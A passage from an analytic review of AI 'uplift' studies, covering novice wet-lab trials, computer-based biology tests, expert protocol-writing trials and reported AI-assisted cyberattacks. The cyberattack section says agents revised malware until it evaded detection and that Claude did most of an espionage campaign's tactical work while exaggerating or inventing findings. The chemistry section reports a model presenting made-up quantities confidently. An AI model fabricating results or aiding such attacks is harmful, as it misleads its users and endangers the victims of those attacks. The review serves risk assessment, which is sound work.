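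Because there were so few successes on the harder tasks, the researchers also combined all five tasks in a single statistical model, an analysis they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Under this model, the probability that AI helps at all is about 85%, and a threefold gain on a typical task is unlikely.

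The 1.42 figure is for one task, and gains on separate tasks can compound. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 on each of three independent tasks, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.9. The same model's estimate for the core sequence was only 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35), probably in part because AI showed no benefit in assembling DNA.

### What nine completions can rule out

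If one more person in the AI group had finished, the two completion rates would have been almost equal, and with two more the AI group's rate would have been higher. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the other group's is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI either cutting a novice's chance of finishing to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

The difference between the rates is more informative, with a standard 95% interval of about −10 to +7 percentage points. The trial therefore makes it unlikely that mid-2025 AI would have helped even one extra novice in ten complete this workflow in eight weeks.

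The researchers had planned for a much larger effect, assuming that 19% would finish without AI and 40% with it. A sample of 150 people would have been enough to detect that gap. At the completion rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

A survey of 77 forecasters found similar optimism. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the forecasters' median predictions from before the results were known.

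| Group | Internet only | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecaster expected a gain of 15 percentage points, which the trial nearly rules out. But expressed as a ratio, the same forecast is 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval. So the trial is strong evidence against the forecast only if uplift is measured as a difference.

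Virologists overestimated the unaided beginners the most, by a factor of more than four. With only 17 virologists, this may be chance, but people who have done a procedure for years may well forget how hard it was at first. If so, expert opinion is a poor substitute for measuring a novice's baseline. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, writes in a post for METR that this baseline had been a major point of disagreement and that establishing it was one of the trial's main uses.

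The results changed forecasters' views of the danger only a little. Parry and colleagues had asked them how likely people were to cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the results, the median probability fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, forecasters raised their median only to 0.7%. Evidently they did not think a lack of laboratory skill was the only thing preventing such outbreaks.

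### Further along, but not finished

Completion rates don't measure partial progress, so Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into steps and recorded how far each person got. A larger share of the AI group reached each step, except for completing the DNA task. The probability that AI helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96% across the tasks.

This resembles the "onboarding" uplift in RAND's hacking trial, where chatbots helped novices most at the start. The uplift here would matter a great deal if the people who got further only needed more time to finish. The trial ended too soon to tell whether someone who was one step short after eight weeks would have finished with more time or had reached a step they couldn't do.

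Participants in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI came to see it as less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Those who used AI more did not do better at growing cells. The extra use may have been worthless, or people who were stuck may have asked more questions.

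The researchers found no evidence that AI's effect depended on participants' previous experience in biology or with AI. However, they could test this only for growing cells, where there were enough successes, and the trial had excluded anyone with much laboratory experience. The result is therefore not evidence that prior knowledge makes no difference.

### Failures that began at the computer

In November 2026, researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, challenged a natural explanation for the trial's result, which is that AI can tell people what to do but can't give them hands-on skill. They had gone through the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focuses on the DNA task. Participants first had to pick the right components from a list and a method for joining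 them, which they could do on a computer without any laboratory skill.

The original analysis was based on the materials people requested, while the reanalysis was based on what each person used in their last attempt. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the trial counted 56 as having requested the right ones, but many of those 56 had also ordered wrong components and then used those. Only 12 of the group succeeded, which made hands-on work look like the bottleneck in the original analysis.

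| What happened to the AI group in the DNA task | People |
| --- | --- |
| Requested no materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong components | 27 |
| Used the right components but the wrong method | 4 |
| Had a workable plan but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

The conversations showed that the models had often given incorrect advice. Of the 60 people who requested materials, 31 had a plan that would have failed even if an expert had carried it out. Only the other 29 reached the hands-on step with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

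The 41% is probably an upper estimate of how well the whole group could have done the practical work, because people who settled on the right plan may have been more careful or more able. If none of the other 31 could have done the hands-on step, only 12 of the 60 (20%) would have succeeded with the right plan. If they were all as good as the 29, about 25 would have. A majority would have failed in either case, so practical skill still mattered, and the reanalysis shows that there was a second bottleneck in addition to it.

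If every other result had stayed the same, perfect advice on the DNA work could have raised the AI group's completion rate from 5% to at most 18%. Completing the workflow required producing the virus, and only 18% of the group managed that. A rate of 18% would still have been nearly three times the internet group's completion rate.

The 41% describes people who had AI, so it doesn't measure uplift on its own. The internet group did about as well on the DNA task without AI. A wrong answer from the model may have made someone fail where they would have succeeded with a search engine, or it may have replaced a mistake they would have made anyway.

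### Badly written questions

Hong and colleagues suggest one reason models can beat experts on biology tests but help beginners so little. Experts write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant details. A beginner may leave out a detail the answer depends on, and then have no way to tell that the reply is wrong.

The reanalysis supports this. SecureBio's Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models were much less reliable than 2026 models when the question was poorly written. The newer models also no longer make several of the mistakes that had misled participants.

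Users need to know less if a model can work out what they meant by a confused question. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model correctly answers 90% of well-written questions and 30% of poor ones, while a newer model correctly answers 95% and 85%, respectively. An expert who writes good questions gains 5 percentage points, and a beginner who writes poor ones gains 55. A test written by experts would not show most of this improvement, which is a good reason to test models on questions that beginners actually asked.

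Better answers may not lead to better results in the laboratory, however. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) argues that people should read a safety evaluation like any other experiment, asking what it measured and which claims that supports. Comparing old and new models measures the quality of their advice, but not whether beginners would follow the better advice or how many would then fail at the bench. Better advice does remove one known cause of failure, and the SecureBio and RAND researchers reasonably expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

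After seeing the 2025 results, forecasters expected little change. They predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Those predictions may be too low if wrong advice contributed as much to the failures as the reanalysis suggests.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

People disagreed about tacit knowledge both before and after the trial. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued that existing models could already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. The Los Alamos researchers, by contrast, regard skill as the usual barrier for untrained people. Hong and colleagues also think some laboratory skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. YouTube was popular in both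 groups, which fits that view.

In October 2026, Jia, Bostock and Mak replied for SecureBio in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, objecting that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Carrying out a whole procedure in order and recognising common failures takes weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to new conditions or diagnosing an undocumented failure can take years. They accept that such expert judgement is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills, so a lack of laboratory experience offers much less protection than many people assume.

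The argument depends on that claim about the simplest route. If an attacker is likely to run into undocumented failures, the slow-to-learn skills matter after all. The trial can't settle this, because participants were given the materials, did simplified versions of some tasks and never had to combine the tasks into one continuous process. Active Site also notes that the virus in its trial is simpler to make than some dangerous ones. On the other hand, participants had only 156 hours and could not study at home, whereas an attacker might work for months.

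The trial's results were mixed. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells within eight weeks, although this task is supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. Hong and colleagues call the success rate much higher than anticipated, although their planning figures had assumed 53% and the result was 55%. The result is good evidence for SecureBio's view that beginners can pick up some bench skills without a teacher. Producing the virus was much harder, and 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan for the DNA task still did not succeed.

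Jia and colleagues also point to the number of people who already have basic laboratory skills. US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and some 7,500 students enter an international bioengineering competition each year. These figures show that a great many people are not beginners. They are weaker evidence that a beginner can learn alone, because most of these people had teachers and equipment. Someone with a biology degree may be a partly informed attacker who lacks only a plan or some expert advice. The trial's entry rule excluded nearly all such people.

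The reanalysis and the reply are not independent, since both come from SecureBio, nine days apart, and Nelly Mak is an author of both. The counts from the notebooks don't depend on anyone's view of tacit knowledge, but the conclusion that lack of skill is a weak barrier needs support from elsewhere.

### Where models still need an expert

Recent tests suggest that AI has not yet replaced the judgement needed at the difficult end of SecureBio's scale. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave five AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to a point where the laboratory had to decide what to do next. They scored each agent's choice on 20 to 22 criteria based on the real decision. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, and the weakest met 18%.

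The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge but had failed to apply it. A user who knows enough to supply that sentence gets much more useful help from the same model than one who doesn't. The newest models may therefore need less help from the user with basic choices but still need it with expert ones.

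The scores are an imperfect measure of judgement, because a laboratory's real decision is not always the only good one. But *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of how well models understand and modify laboratory procedures, supports the same conclusion. Models were comparatively good at drawing conclusions from evidence and worse at guessing what an expert would consider the most likely explanation or the best approach. Working scientists report something similar. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps less with laboratory work.

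### Los Alamos and the missing repeat

Only one other hands-on trial with published results for both groups comes close to this one, the ten-person Los Alamos pilot. AI users led by three successes to one after the first attempt. Participants who failed could try again, and Romero-Severson and colleagues report a narrower gap after two attempts, with four of five succeeding with AI and three of five without. However, they describe only one additional success in the internet group in the second round, which would make its total two.

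The pilot is weak evidence about beginners working without expert help, because experts helped participants who got stuck. That help probably made the groups' results more alike by getting both past the points where AI might have made a difference. The researchers concluded that their task was too easy to separate the groups well. Active Site's workflow, by contrast, was so hard that hardly anyone in either group finished it.

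Los Alamos recommends that trials let everyone attempt every stage, including people who failed the previous one. In the Active Site trial, people had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce a virus, so the later results came from a selected group. Giving everyone a fresh start at each stage would show where beginners get stuck and whether AI helps them there.

Much of the newer work tests models without human users. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published on the same day as the reanalysis, introduces 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw data from routine experiments. Tests like this are quick to repeat, whereas the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Developers released four leading models while the trial was running.

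Righetti proposes in his METR post that researchers run such trials about twice a year and use them to check the faster tests run in between. He adds that this works only if developers can tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result, which they can't do once they have let people download the model.

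## Beginners and trained biologists on computer-based tasks

The eight-week laboratory trial was expensive, and nearly all its participants were beginners at laboratory work. Tests in which people answer questions or write plans at a computer are much cheaper, and researchers have run them with both beginners and trained biologists. AI has raised scores on these tests far more than it helped beginners in the laboratory. Better answers and plans are most useful to people who can find and fix the remaining mistakes.

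### Two studies from 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a test with 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Everyone worked on five research tasks. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing which came from GPT-4 users.

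GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. It raised completeness by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons. With about 25 people in each group, the study could detect only very large effects.

The results don't show how much of the experts' larger gain came from their knowledge of biology. That knowledge may have helped them use the model, and they did ask more detailed questions. But OpenAI also gave them a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the public version and spent time trying to get around its safeguards. By one count, about 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts'. OpenAI warns against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the groups,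 because the students were more educated and experienced than it had intended.

RAND's planning exercise, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, appeared in the same month. Teams wrote attack plans using either the internet alone or the internet and one of two language models. RAND found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other. OpenAI saw a hint of uplift where RAND saw none, and says one reason is that RAND's participants used public models and ran into refusals. OpenAI's study also had more participants, who worked alone on much shorter tasks.

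Both studies tested models that are now far out of date, but one of OpenAI's observations may have held up better. Its researchers found that step-by-step methods and troubleshooting tips were already easily available online, and thought laboratory access or expertise was more likely to be the bottleneck than information.

### Beginners on eight biology tests

Two years later, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered short questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most of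 them did one long coding task with or without AI. Those with AI could use several models at once, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes beginners with AI as 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The ratio of the accuracies is about 3.5. The gain is large by either measure, but beginners with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong.

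The table shows average scores on five of the eight tests. The experts could use the internet but not AI.

| Test | Beginners with AI | Experts | Models alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | 28% | 22% | – |
| Work with human pathogens | 41% | 31% | 41% |
| Molecular biology methods | 25% | 33% | 49% |
| LAB-Bench (practical biology research) | 42% | – | 61% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | 28% | – | 11% on average, 21% for the best |

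Beginners without AI scored 5% on virology troubleshooting and 10% on the human pathogen test. Beginners with AI outscored the experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert results, including these two.

The comparison favours the beginners, because they had up to an hour and a half on most of the short tests, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The study also had no group of experts with AI. It therefore shows that beginners with AI can match hurried experts without it, but not whether expertise still matters when both groups have the same models.

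### What the beginner adds

On the molecular biology test, beginners with AI scored about half as high as the models did alone. Their involvement made the result worse, since copying a good model's answers would have earned a higher score.

The 49% and 61% in the table appear to be for the best model on each test. A beginner with several models couldn't have known which would be best, and this explains part of the gap. On the human pathogen test, beginners did about as well as the average model.

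The rest probably comes from how beginners judged the answers. About 83% of those with AI tried to verify what it told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Checking helps only if the person can recognise a right answer. Suppose a model answers half the questions correctly, and a beginner rejects 40% of its answers at random and substitutes guesses that are right 5% of the time. The score falls from 50% to 32%. An expert who corrected half the model's mistakes and left its correct answers alone would raise the score to 75%. Zhang and colleagues did find that beginners who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

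The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, on which beginners with AI scored 28%, more than the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions. But the higher score is weak evidence that the beginners' own judgement helped. A few participants found the exact questions posted online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early. Beginners could also search the web, while the models answered from a single prompt.

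If beginners lower a model's score, the study underestimates how well a beginner could do by trusting the model more. With newer models, a beginner could do even better this way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 on its own scored 56% on a virology troubleshooting test on which experts averaged 22%. That is about twice what the beginners scored on such questions with 2025 models. But blind trust is a poor strategy for a real project, because one wrong answer can ruin every later step.

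Beginners were also bad at knowing when they were right. When participants with AI said they were 100% confident, they scored about 45% on average. If a project depended on five such answers and the errors were independent, all five would be right about 2% of the time. Participants without AI were even more overconfident, scoring about 35% at the same stated confidence.

The study's warning about safeguards is less firmly supported than its accuracy results. Nearly 90% of participants with AI gave no indication that they had found safeguards hard to overcome, but this figure comes from free-text notes, and people may not have mentioned every difficulty. Refusals can also vary greatly between models. When SecureBio later tested Claude Opus 4 and GPT 5.4, they refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in the human pathogen and molecular biology tests.

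### A research paper that removed the advantage

AI gave no measurable advantage on the longest task, a virology design problem lasting up to 13 hours. Beginners without AI scored 58% and those with it 53%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

All the participants had received the published paper that the task was based on. Zhang and colleagues think this explains the result, because participants didn't have to find the right source themselves. The baseline was 58% on this task, compared with about 5% across the whole study. A model that mainly helps people find the right paper gives little uplift to someone who already has it.

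This explanation is plausible but untested, since nobody attempted the task without the paper. The task also differed from the others in length and format, and the instructions for human participants left out a required section. A fair test would give the paper to a random half of each group, which would show how much of the AI's help the paper replaces.

Beginners can also fail for reasons other than a missing source. On one coding task, AI raised the average score from 17% to 78%. On another, nobody scored any points, with or without AI. An average across eight tests hides these differences, which matter to an attacker who needs to complete every step.

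### Trained biologists writing laboratory procedures

Much of the evidence about trained biologists comes from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed a human trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan. One group could use Claude without its safeguards, and Anthropic compared it with people who had only basic internet resources, the most easily accessible alternative to a model. According to Zhang and colleagues, the uplift in these early trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

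Anthropic then recruited biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defence, and gave them 16 hours to write a complete procedure for a difficult virology task. The grading scale had 96 points and listed 18 critical failures, any of which would make the whole procedure fail. Anthropic reports the average results in its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

| Who wrote the procedure | Procedures | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
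| --- | --- | --- |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better procedures than six biologists with only the internet. The two groups reportedly averaged about 0.64 and 0.37 of the available points, a ratio of about 1.7. The earlier Opus 4.5 trial had a higher reported uplift, about 1.97 times, even though its participants made more critical errors. The likely reason is that each trial had its own internet-only group. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, gives 0.27 as an internet-only average. If that was the baseline in the Opus 4.5 trial, people with Opus 4.5 averaged about 0.53. The older model would then have the larger ratio only because its comparison group did worse,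 which can easily happen by chance in groups this small.

The table also gives a rare estimate of how much a newer model helps someone who already has a good one. People with Mythos Preview made about two fewer critical errors on average than those with Opus 4.6. A newer model isn't always more helpful, though, since people with Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than those with the older Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have helped.

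On average, even biologists with doctoral training added little to what the model could do alone. All five procedures that Mythos Preview wrote as an agent scored at or above the middle of the range for biologists using the same model. But the best of the five reached the 83rd percentile, so about two of the twelve biologists beat all five. The best procedure from a biologist had two critical failures, while the agent's procedures had three to five each. Some biologists did better than the agent and others did worse. Novices in the reverse-engineering study varied in a similar way, which their average did not show. The agent also had more tools than the biologists' version of the model, so the comparison does not isolate what the biologists contributed.

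None of the biologists produced a complete procedure. Similarly, when ten biologists with doctorates used Mythos Preview in a separate trial to write plans for a catastrophic attack, expert graders judged no plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. In some cases the model elaborated on a user's unworkable idea without challenging it. The trial had no internet-only group, so it shows what these biologists could do with the model but not how much the model helped them.

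People with specialist experience in virology or weapons defence, by contrast, consistently reached largely feasible plans with Mythos Preview. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model multiplies abilities people already have. However, the company acknowledges that such specialists can find credible routes without it, so their success alone is not evidence of uplift. On a scale from 0 to 4, the median specialist rated the model's help at 2, meaning it saved meaningful time, and none gave it a 4. This help is mostly throughput uplift, as in the earlier worked example, where the expert's chance of success could not improve.

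### Specialists against general biologists

Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a more direct comparison of people with different knowledge. Six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models. Three of the biologists specialized in the task's field, and three were general microbiologists. Each pair had 16 hours to solve a defensive problem in plant science with access to Mythos 5, and independent experts graded the results.

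Two of the three general teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic concludes that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage, and treats the exercise as its strongest single piece of evidence that the model can replace scarce expertise.

Six teams are enough to support only part of this conclusion. If both kinds of team were equally good, general biologists would take the top two places by luck one time in five, so the result is no reason to think that generalists do better. It is stronger evidence against a large specialist advantage. If scores followed a bell curve and specialists averaged one standard deviation higher, a specialist team would beat a general one about three times in four, and general teams would take both top places only about 3% of the time.

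However, no team worked without AI, so the exercise can't show that the model closed the gap. Specialists may have had little advantage on this problem even without AI. They may also have used the model less well or had less experienced partners. Randomly assigning the model within each skill level would have shown whether it narrowed the gap, but this wasn't done here or in the hacking contests.

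Anthropic repeated the exercise on the same kind of problem for Claude Mythos 5.1, with two specialist teams and three general teams. This time the specialists scored slightly higher, according to Anthropic's card for that model. The graders could not reliably tell which teams had a specialist, and the best general team beat one specialist team on every measure. The specialists did slightly better because they noticed technical details that the model had missed, including a conflict between two parts of a design.

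The two exercises suggest that specialists with these models have at most a modest advantage over general biologists. They provide much less evidence about beginners, because every general biologist had a doctorate and the comparison was between neighbouring fields of biology rather than between untrained people and experts. Each general biologist also had a partner who knew how to get good work from a model. Anthropic says that getting the best scientific results from its models still takes substantial expertise in both science and language models, and that performance drops quickly when the user guides the model badly.

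The gain in speed may have been large for both kinds of team. Graders of the Mythos 5 exercise estimated that the work would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI tools, about 36 times the two days it took with the model. In the later exercise, seven of the nine participants who gave a rating said the task would have been impossible without the model. Both figures are opinions, since nobody tried the work without such help, and people who have just relied heavily on a tool may overestimate how badly they would have done without it.

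### Who notices the mistakes

Several specialists tested Mythos Preview and independently concluded that it helps users most in the areas they know least about. One cautioned that this might partly be an illusion, because people are worse at noticing errors outside their own field. Anthropic's card for the model does not resolve this question.

Evidence from two later models, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, supports the caution. Reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found order-of-magnitude errors and figures that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. The model readily revised its optimistic plans when someone objected, so an attacker who knows enough to object gets better help from it. Anthropic's science fellows, who also tested the model, said they needed their subject knowledge to ask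 questions that drew out useful information.

Anthropic reports that chemists testing Mythos 5 saw the same pattern. The model presented calculated quantities with equal confidence whether it had found them in a source or made them up, and the chemists could tell which only by redoing the calculations. Doing that usually takes training that a beginner lacks.

Anthropic also ran a small chemistry trial, in which seven chemists with doctorates had Mythos 5 and three had only the internet. The card reports significant uplift, even for "non-expert" users. This term could mislead readers thinking of the general public, because here it means chemists with doctorates but no weapons expertise. The card also reports that the model helped users with more scientific expertise more. Three people are too few for a reliable baseline, and ratings of how much a model helped do not measure the change in success.

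Ratings can vary widely even among specialists. Two of the chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1 compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave its help a score of 0. With a panel this small, replacing one person could change the overall result. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, agrees with Anthropic's overall judgement of the model but objects that the judgement depends on the subjective ratings of perhaps fewer than ten experts and that no outside organisation checked the biological and chemical results. Anthropic sells the models it tests and pays for stricter safeguards when it finds too much danger, so independent checks would make its findings more credible.

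### From a better score to a working result

The size of the gain depends partly on what researchers count as success. Zhang and colleagues scored separate answers, so a beginner could gain points on one question after failing another. Anthropic's 96-point scale gave biologists credit for each sound part of a written procedure. But a procedure that earns most of the points is still useless if it has one critical failure.

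A simple calculation shows how much the two measures can differ. If all 18 critical failures are equally likely and independent, a biologist who averages 4.3 failures avoids each one about 76% of the time, so the chance of avoiding all 18 is 0.76 to the 18th power, or about 0.7%. At the 6.6 failures that biologists averaged with Opus 4.6, the chance is about 0.03%. Changing models therefore makes a sound procedure 27 times as likely but raises its probability by less than one percentage point.

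The result is different if the same draft goes to someone who can find and repair four in five of the remaining mistakes.

| Reader of the draft | Sound procedure, Opus 4.6 draft | Sound procedure, Mythos Preview draft | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repairs no mistakes | 0.03% | 0.7% | 0.7 points |
| Repairs four in five | 25% | 41% | 16 points |

The more knowledgeable reader gains over 20 times as much from the better model in absolute terms, though the relative gain is far smaller. These percentages are only illustrative, because real failures are unlikely to be independent. A reader this skilled might also write a good procedure without any model. People who can repair a draft but would struggle to write one gain the most.

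Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 critical failures notable. By the same calculation, about 15% of procedures would be sound without any repairs if the average were exactly 1.8. None of Anthropic's groups came close to that average, but a model with a higher average could still be valuable to a reader who catches mistakes.

A sound procedure can still fail in the laboratory. Anthropic stresses that a large gap would remain between even a perfect score and successful execution, and that the task in its trial is difficult for experts too. The eight-week trial gives some idea of that gap for beginners, but the gap is much smaller for a biologist with years of bench experience. None of the computer-based studies tested whether a better plan led such a biologist to a better result in the laboratory.

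## How skilled the attackers were in recorded AI-assisted attacks

Several companies publish reports on people who have used AI in real attacks, mostly on computer systems. The attackers range from a criminal who could not fix failed attacks to teams working for governments. AI helped low-skilled attackers reach many easy targets and took over much of the skilled teams' routine work. These reports are poor evidence of uplift because nobody knows how the same attackers would have done without AI.

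Four cases cover most of the range of attacker skill. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes the attacks on network devices. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers the political activist and the group with students. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) covers the state-sponsored team.

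| Attackers | Reported skill | Targets | Reported break-ins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One criminal or a very small group, early 2026 | Low to medium | Network devices in over 55 countries | Over 600 devices |
| Lone political activist, spring 2026 | "Low-level" before AI | 42 organisations | At least 14 |
| Chinese-speaking group including two undergraduates, 2026 | No overall rating | About 50 organisations | Three described |
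| Chinese state-sponsored team, September 2025 | High | About 30 organisations | A handful |

Comparing how many targets each attacker broke into does not show who was more skilled. The activist got into a third of the targets and the state-sponsored team into far fewer, but that team was attacking government agencies and major technology companies, and Anthropic banned its accounts partway through the campaign.

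### Six hundred devices with weak passwords

The criminal in the AWS case could already run standard hacking tools and automate routine tasks. At least two commercial AI services supplied attack plans, instructions and code. The amount of code would normally suggest a well-resourced development team.

Getting into the devices took little skill because their owners had left the login pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second authentication step. AI increased the scale of the attack. Someone who can try twice as many devices can expect twice as many break-ins, even if the chance of getting into each one stays the same.

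From there the attacker got deep into several organisations' networks, but mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks. When a network differed from the AI's plan, the attacker struggled to adapt, could not work out why an exploit had failed, and moved on to easier victims. The attacker seems to have had some of the knowledge needed, and AI does not seem to have supplied the rest.

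RAND's later test, in which Claude Code solved every challenge with almost no help, doesn't show that better agents have removed this limit, because RAND used targets that it knew someone could break into. Some of the criminal's intended victims, by contrast, had already fixed the flaws that the criminal tried to exploit, so an expert trying the same flaws would have failed too.

AWS had unusually good evidence of the attacker's skill, because the attacker had left plans, code and victims' data on a publicly accessible server. The files included notes on repeated failures, which show the limits of someone's ability much better than a list of their questions to a chatbot.

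Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a seller of ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The seller had only basic coding skills but offered packages for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic judged that this person could not have built or repaired the core parts without AI. If that is right, AI let someone who would otherwise likely have bought ransomware make and sell it. The seller's customers gained less, since other criminals were already selling similar software.

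### An activist and a group with students

Anthropic presents a French-speaking activist as evidence that AI can turn "low-level" political hackers into serious threats. With Claude's help, the activist exploited a previously undocumented flaw in website software to break into at least four sites. The activist also used tens of millions of stolen records to build a search service that exposed people connected to a political movement.

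Anthropic does not describe what the activist could do before using AI. "Low-level" seems to describe such hackers in general. This activist organised several AI agents and had different models check one another's findings, which suggests at least some experience with software. The case is good evidence that one person with AI can do what looks like a team's work, but weaker evidence that the person started as a novice.

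The two students also had relevant training. They were studying computing and communications, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Their group used Claude around the clock to search for unknown flaws. The group found several in a major security product and confirmed them in its own laboratory. Another search produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. An untrained person might get the same list from the model but would find it much harder to set up a laboratory and tell which flaws were real.

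The group took data from an education company, reached a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. Its automated searches covered several continents, but its members focused their hands-on work on victims in China, and Anthropic does not explain why.

### Teams working for governments

The Chinese state-sponsored team already had money, organisation and people who knew which targets mattered. It built a system in which Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Its operators chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, people spent two to ten minutes on a stage that took Claude one to four hours.

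That share of the work allows a rough estimate of the labour saved, though it does not measure uplift. If the operators would otherwise have done everything themselves, cutting their share to between 10 and 20% would let the same team run five to ten times as many operations. The true figure is probably lower, because some of Claude's work was useless. Anthropic found that the model often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as discoveries, so the team had to check its results. An operator without the skill to check them would have got less from the same system.

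Anthropic based its high rating on the team's resources and professional coordination. The tools were mostly free and widely available. Anthropic infers that less experienced groups could now attempt attacks on this scale, and the cases from 2026 give this some support. But copying the system would not give those groups the team's judgement about targets.

A Russian-speaking espionage group used AI to speed up work that such groups had long done by hand. Anthropic connects it to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state, because its methods and targets fit earlier public reports. When security products detected the group's malware, AI agents revised it until it evaded detection. The group targeted more than 20 organisations and stole hundreds of gigabytes of data. Its members intervened mainly to improve the automated process. Since the group already had custom tools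 and knew whom it wanted to spy on, AI probably mostly increased its throughput.

### Working scientists in the biology cases

The people in Anthropic's five biology cases were all working scientists. Their research could have helped a weapons programme, but Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm, and none of the cases involved an attack. In one case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weaker models over several weeks. Anthropic judged the uplift limited and mostly clerical, such as help with data analysis and study design. In another, a user drafted a complete grant application in about an hour with the much stronger Opus 5.

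Novices may be attempting this kind of misuse even though none appear in these cases. Anthropic designed its biological safeguards mainly to stop novices, and it chose these cases to illustrate research whose purpose is hard to judge, so a beginner who openly asked for a weapon would not have been a suitable example.

### Google's 12,000 attempts

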